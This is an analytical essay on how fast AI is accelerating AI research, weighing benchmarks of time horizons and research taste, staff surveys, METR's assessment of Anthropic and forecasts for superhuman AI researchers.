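Horizons also vary widely with the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's earlier suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are perhaps two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, so the same AI could have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on a company's ordinary work.

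Models did much worse when METR set them tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But designing a useful evaluation is a normal part of AI research, so an AI that can't do it is still well short of SAR, whatever its time horizon.

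### Tests of research taste

Tests of research taste show a similar split. On tasks with a clear score, Anthropic's models matched experts in P-Zero Research's preliminary results and beat them in Sherburn's. These tasks leave out the choice of which problem to work on. If they covered all of research taste, AI would already be close to SAR on taste or past it.

Anthropic ran a test closer to everyday research, comparing an AI's proposed next steps with the human researcher's in real research sessions. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that judges preferred the AI's proposal in 50% of cases with Opus 4.7 and 60% with Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. These results are impressive, but a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning steps were. It also doesn't measure whether the project was worth starting, and a researcher can spend months choosing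 sensible next steps on one that wasn't.

On *TASTE*, which uses pairs of whole proposals, Fable 5 scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for people. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so chance could move a model's score by about 10 percentage points either way. That is probably too little to explain the gap between Fable 5 and people, but small differences between models could be due to chance. Anthropic used an AI, Opus 4.6, to write the proposals, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise the best researchers' best ideas.

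A more basic problem is that *TASTE* treats human preferences as the right answers. An AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose a point every time it correctly disagreed with them. So a benchmark like this can show that AI is worse than people or about as good, but not that it is better.

Scoring AIs' predictions against what later happens avoids this ceiling. The benchmark *Proof of Time* gives a model only the evidence available at some date and has it forecast later developments, such as citation counts, awards and record scores. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* scores predictions against the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. On either test, an AI can get credit for a correct prediction even if every expert was wrong. Experimental results are a better measure of research taste than citations, which partly reflect what is fashionable.

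Forecasting results is a different skill from having ideas. The research institute Ai2 simulated 12 months of AI research with language models and found the output less diverse and less novel than what human researchers had produced. The models were weak at generating the new work, rather than at picking teams or earlier papers to build on. Together with METR's useless evaluations, this suggests that AI's originality may lag behind its skill at choosing among experiments. A company whose AI had this weakness would still want human researchers, even if the AI beat them on every scored test.

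### What researchers report about their own work

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used one such survey in its February risk report, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

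By October 2026, reported speedups at Anthropic had reached 12-fold in informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli tested whether such numbers were believable by working out what Anthropic should be willing to sacrifice to keep its best models. If AI really makes each researcher 7 times faster, the company should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or give up 91% of its experiment compute, rather than lose those models.

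The headcount figure follows if extra people help only by the square root of their number, as in the AI Futures Model. Then a company whose researchers work $s$ times faster with AI would give up a share of them equal to

$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{s^2}$$

$h$ is 98% when $s$ is 7 and over 99% when $s$ is 12. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about this trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the formula, giving up 40% of headcount corresponds to a speedup of only 1.3.

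The two companies may differ, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the difference in their questions. People easily remember an afternoon when AI saved them a week of work, while asking them about a trade makes them consider all of their work. But OpenAI's question understates the total speedup because it leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

Trades are also much closer to the definition of SAR. A company could ask its researchers the same question every few months and watch the share rise. It would still have to ask about replacing them with the world's best, and researchers may be reluctant to say that their colleagues are dispensable.

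### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and gives the date when AI could build and train models itself as "20XX?". The company has also published a graph of how many research tasks AI does at each level of automation. Benjamin Todd extrapolates this graph in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and finds that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year.

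The share of tasks AI has taken over is easier to measure than a speedup, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest ones, and people take on new tasks once AI does the old ones. The amount of code written is an even worse measure. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, a commenter considers a team that spends half its time on work other than coding and needs code and that other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the code the team writes. If a company writes eight times as much, the proportions must have changed, and much of the extra code may be for ideas that nobody would previously have thought worth trying.

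### The measured pace at Anthropic

The most influential evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

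METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

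METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is the weakest part of the argument, because the index measures only how fast models improve, not why. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but that leaves several other possible causes.

One is compute for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks METR neglected. If it grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. On a log scale that is about 30% of a doubling, leaving a factor of 1.6 to explain. Tadepalli concludes that experiment compute probably mattered about as much as AI. That would require considerably more extra compute than in this example, but the basic point is strong, since a company has good reason to give its researchers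 more chips when they become more productive.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's faster progress is that it adopted a training method late. nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, but the industry's best models did not speed up twice. Few people credited AI agents with the 2024 change, because agents were not yet good enough. The training method behind that change could also account for much of Anthropic's later doubling.

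METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The two explanations also imply different trends, because a new training method should raise the pace to a new steady level, while help from ever-better AIs should keep raising it.

The existing data can't settle this. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the index also fits a one-time jump with Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz adds that with public models alone, one could still argue for a jump with no change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make an unchanged rate much harder to believe, and including the latest one raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

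Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. It also reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

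This uncertainty already matters for Anthropic's commitments. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says only that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

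### From a 1.7-fold speedup to a date

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives almost exactly this:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

AI's contribution would be 1.2 at the low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration (1.3) and 2.4 at the high end (3). With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, it would be 1.3.

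Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. In Greenblatt's model, as Tadepalli applies it, researchers would have to work about 7 times faster to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold. The 1.3-fold speedup in researchers' work implied by OpenAI's survey would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

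The AI Futures Project had not expected this. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although as recently as August the group had thought progress was slower than in the scenario.

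They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending AI's speedup of software research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
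| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives the later date when it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The fourth gives July if AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier, and December if the speedups staff reported are accurate. The filtered model's date also moves later when its runs have to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because that implies slower growth.

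These methods are less independent than they look in the table, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Two of them rely on staff reports, and the first and last both depend on AI's current research taste, which nobody has measured well. The next table shows how much the estimate of current taste matters. It uses Lifland's August estimate that taste rises by 2.3 standard deviations (SDs) per year at the 2025 pace, and places the best researcher 3.1 SDs above the median.

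| AI's research taste in September 2026 | Best researcher's level at the 2025 pace | At 1.4 times that pace | At twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | January 2028 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 25th percentile | May 2028 | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| 1.5 SDs below the median | September 2028 | February 2028 | September 2027 |

If AI already matched the median researcher in September, it would match the best by early 2028 without any acceleration. If it was 1.5 SDs below the median, it would not match the best until September 2027, even at the doubled pace. The starting point matters about half as much as the whole dispute over the pace, and the tests of taste give conflicting results. All these dates assume that AI can do all the coding by then.

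Another problem with filtering the model is that it treats the 1.7 as a fact. Someone who believed the August forecast, which gave this speedup a 4% chance, would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speedup was real as if it wasn't, just to make it an even bet. Noisy benchmark data with a disputed cause probably aren't that strong, though the redacted evidence might be. The forecasters clearly decided that their model was wrong, which is reasonable, but then the runs that pass the filter are a shaky guide to what comes next. They looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

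The group gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. This goes further beyond the evidence than its forecast of SAR in 2027, because METR studied only AI research and mostly used tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates greatly. That view seems to fit the public evidence better than the group's does.

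### No speedup at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

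This is compatible with METR's findings about Anthropic, because the companies use different AIs and different indexes. But it makes it harder to assume that any company with AI of roughly this ability would match Anthropic's pace. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found across all developers.

The company's own account has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer models in mind. AI can also be a major contributor while the overall pace stays the same and an index rises steadily, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

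Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent public models are evidence against AI help having a large effect. Six months earlier, the company's public models were far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If AI help were decisive, a company with weaker internal AIs should have fallen further behind, yet the gap narrowed. The argument has some force, but companies keep their best models private for varying lengths of time, so the smaller gap between public models may reflect release schedules.

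### Telling an SAR from a SIAR

Once AIs outperform every researcher, the pace of progress becomes a poor guide to how skilled they are. Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier rises from 25 at SAR to 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). But running more copies, or running them faster, also raises the pace, so an SAR with many chips could speed up progress as much as an SIAR with few.

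The index would also be hard to maintain. It now rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which implies roughly 15 a year before the acceleration. If half of ordinary progress comes from software, multiplying software progress by 25 would raise that earlier rate to around 200 points a year, and testers would have to keep writing harder benchmarks to measure it.

For a more direct test, a company could give its AIs and its best researchers the same chips, coding agents and goal, such as cutting the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If the AIs matched the best researchers, they would have the research taste of an SAR. To test for a SIAR, the company could increase the humans' compute until their results matched the AIs'. The extra compute would act like a handicap in Go, so the AIs could still be measured against people even when no person is as good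 as they are.

The forecasters' ratios of 3.7 to 4.35 between top and median researchers imply that a SIAR's experiments should be 14 to 19 times as valuable as the top researcher's. If value rises in proportion to compute, the humans would need 14 to 19 times as many chips to keep up. If compute has diminishing returns, as in the AI Futures Model, they would need about 70 times as many chips to match a 16-fold lead. The company would have to determine which relationship holds before it could interpret the result.

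Statistical noise is a relatively small problem. Sherburn's estimate for Opus 5.5 has an upper bound 3.8 times its lower bound, while SAR and SIAR differ by a factor of around 16. Even a test with eight tasks could distinguish SAR from SIAR, provided the tasks left enough room for improvement. The larger risk is that the AIs do very well at the goal they are given but would have been bad at choosing it themselves.

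Predictions of experimental results would help with this, because a company could use them to compare many possible directions. Before each experiment, the AIs and the researchers would record what they expected and how much they thought the result would matter. Success rates can show only a limited lead, because they can't exceed 100%. If the best researcher's ideas work 10% of the time, an AI can be at most 10 times better by that measure. A 16-fold lead would show up only on problems where the best people succeed about 6% of the time or less. On easier problems, the test would have to count how valuable each success was.

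A company could compare each AI with its predecessor on discoveries that people could not make with any amount of compute. If each of four generations needed half the experiment compute of the one before to get the same result, the last would be 16 times as efficient as the AI before the first. Chess and Go ratings extend above human level in a similar way, through games between programs. Errors would build up over successive comparisons, and the comparisons would not reveal a bias that all the generations share.

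Either method might take too long in a fast takeoff. METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic used about a year of scores, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the time from SAR to SIAR was under four months. A company that wanted to know when it had passed SIAR would need to design the test and record its best researchers' results before it had an SAR.
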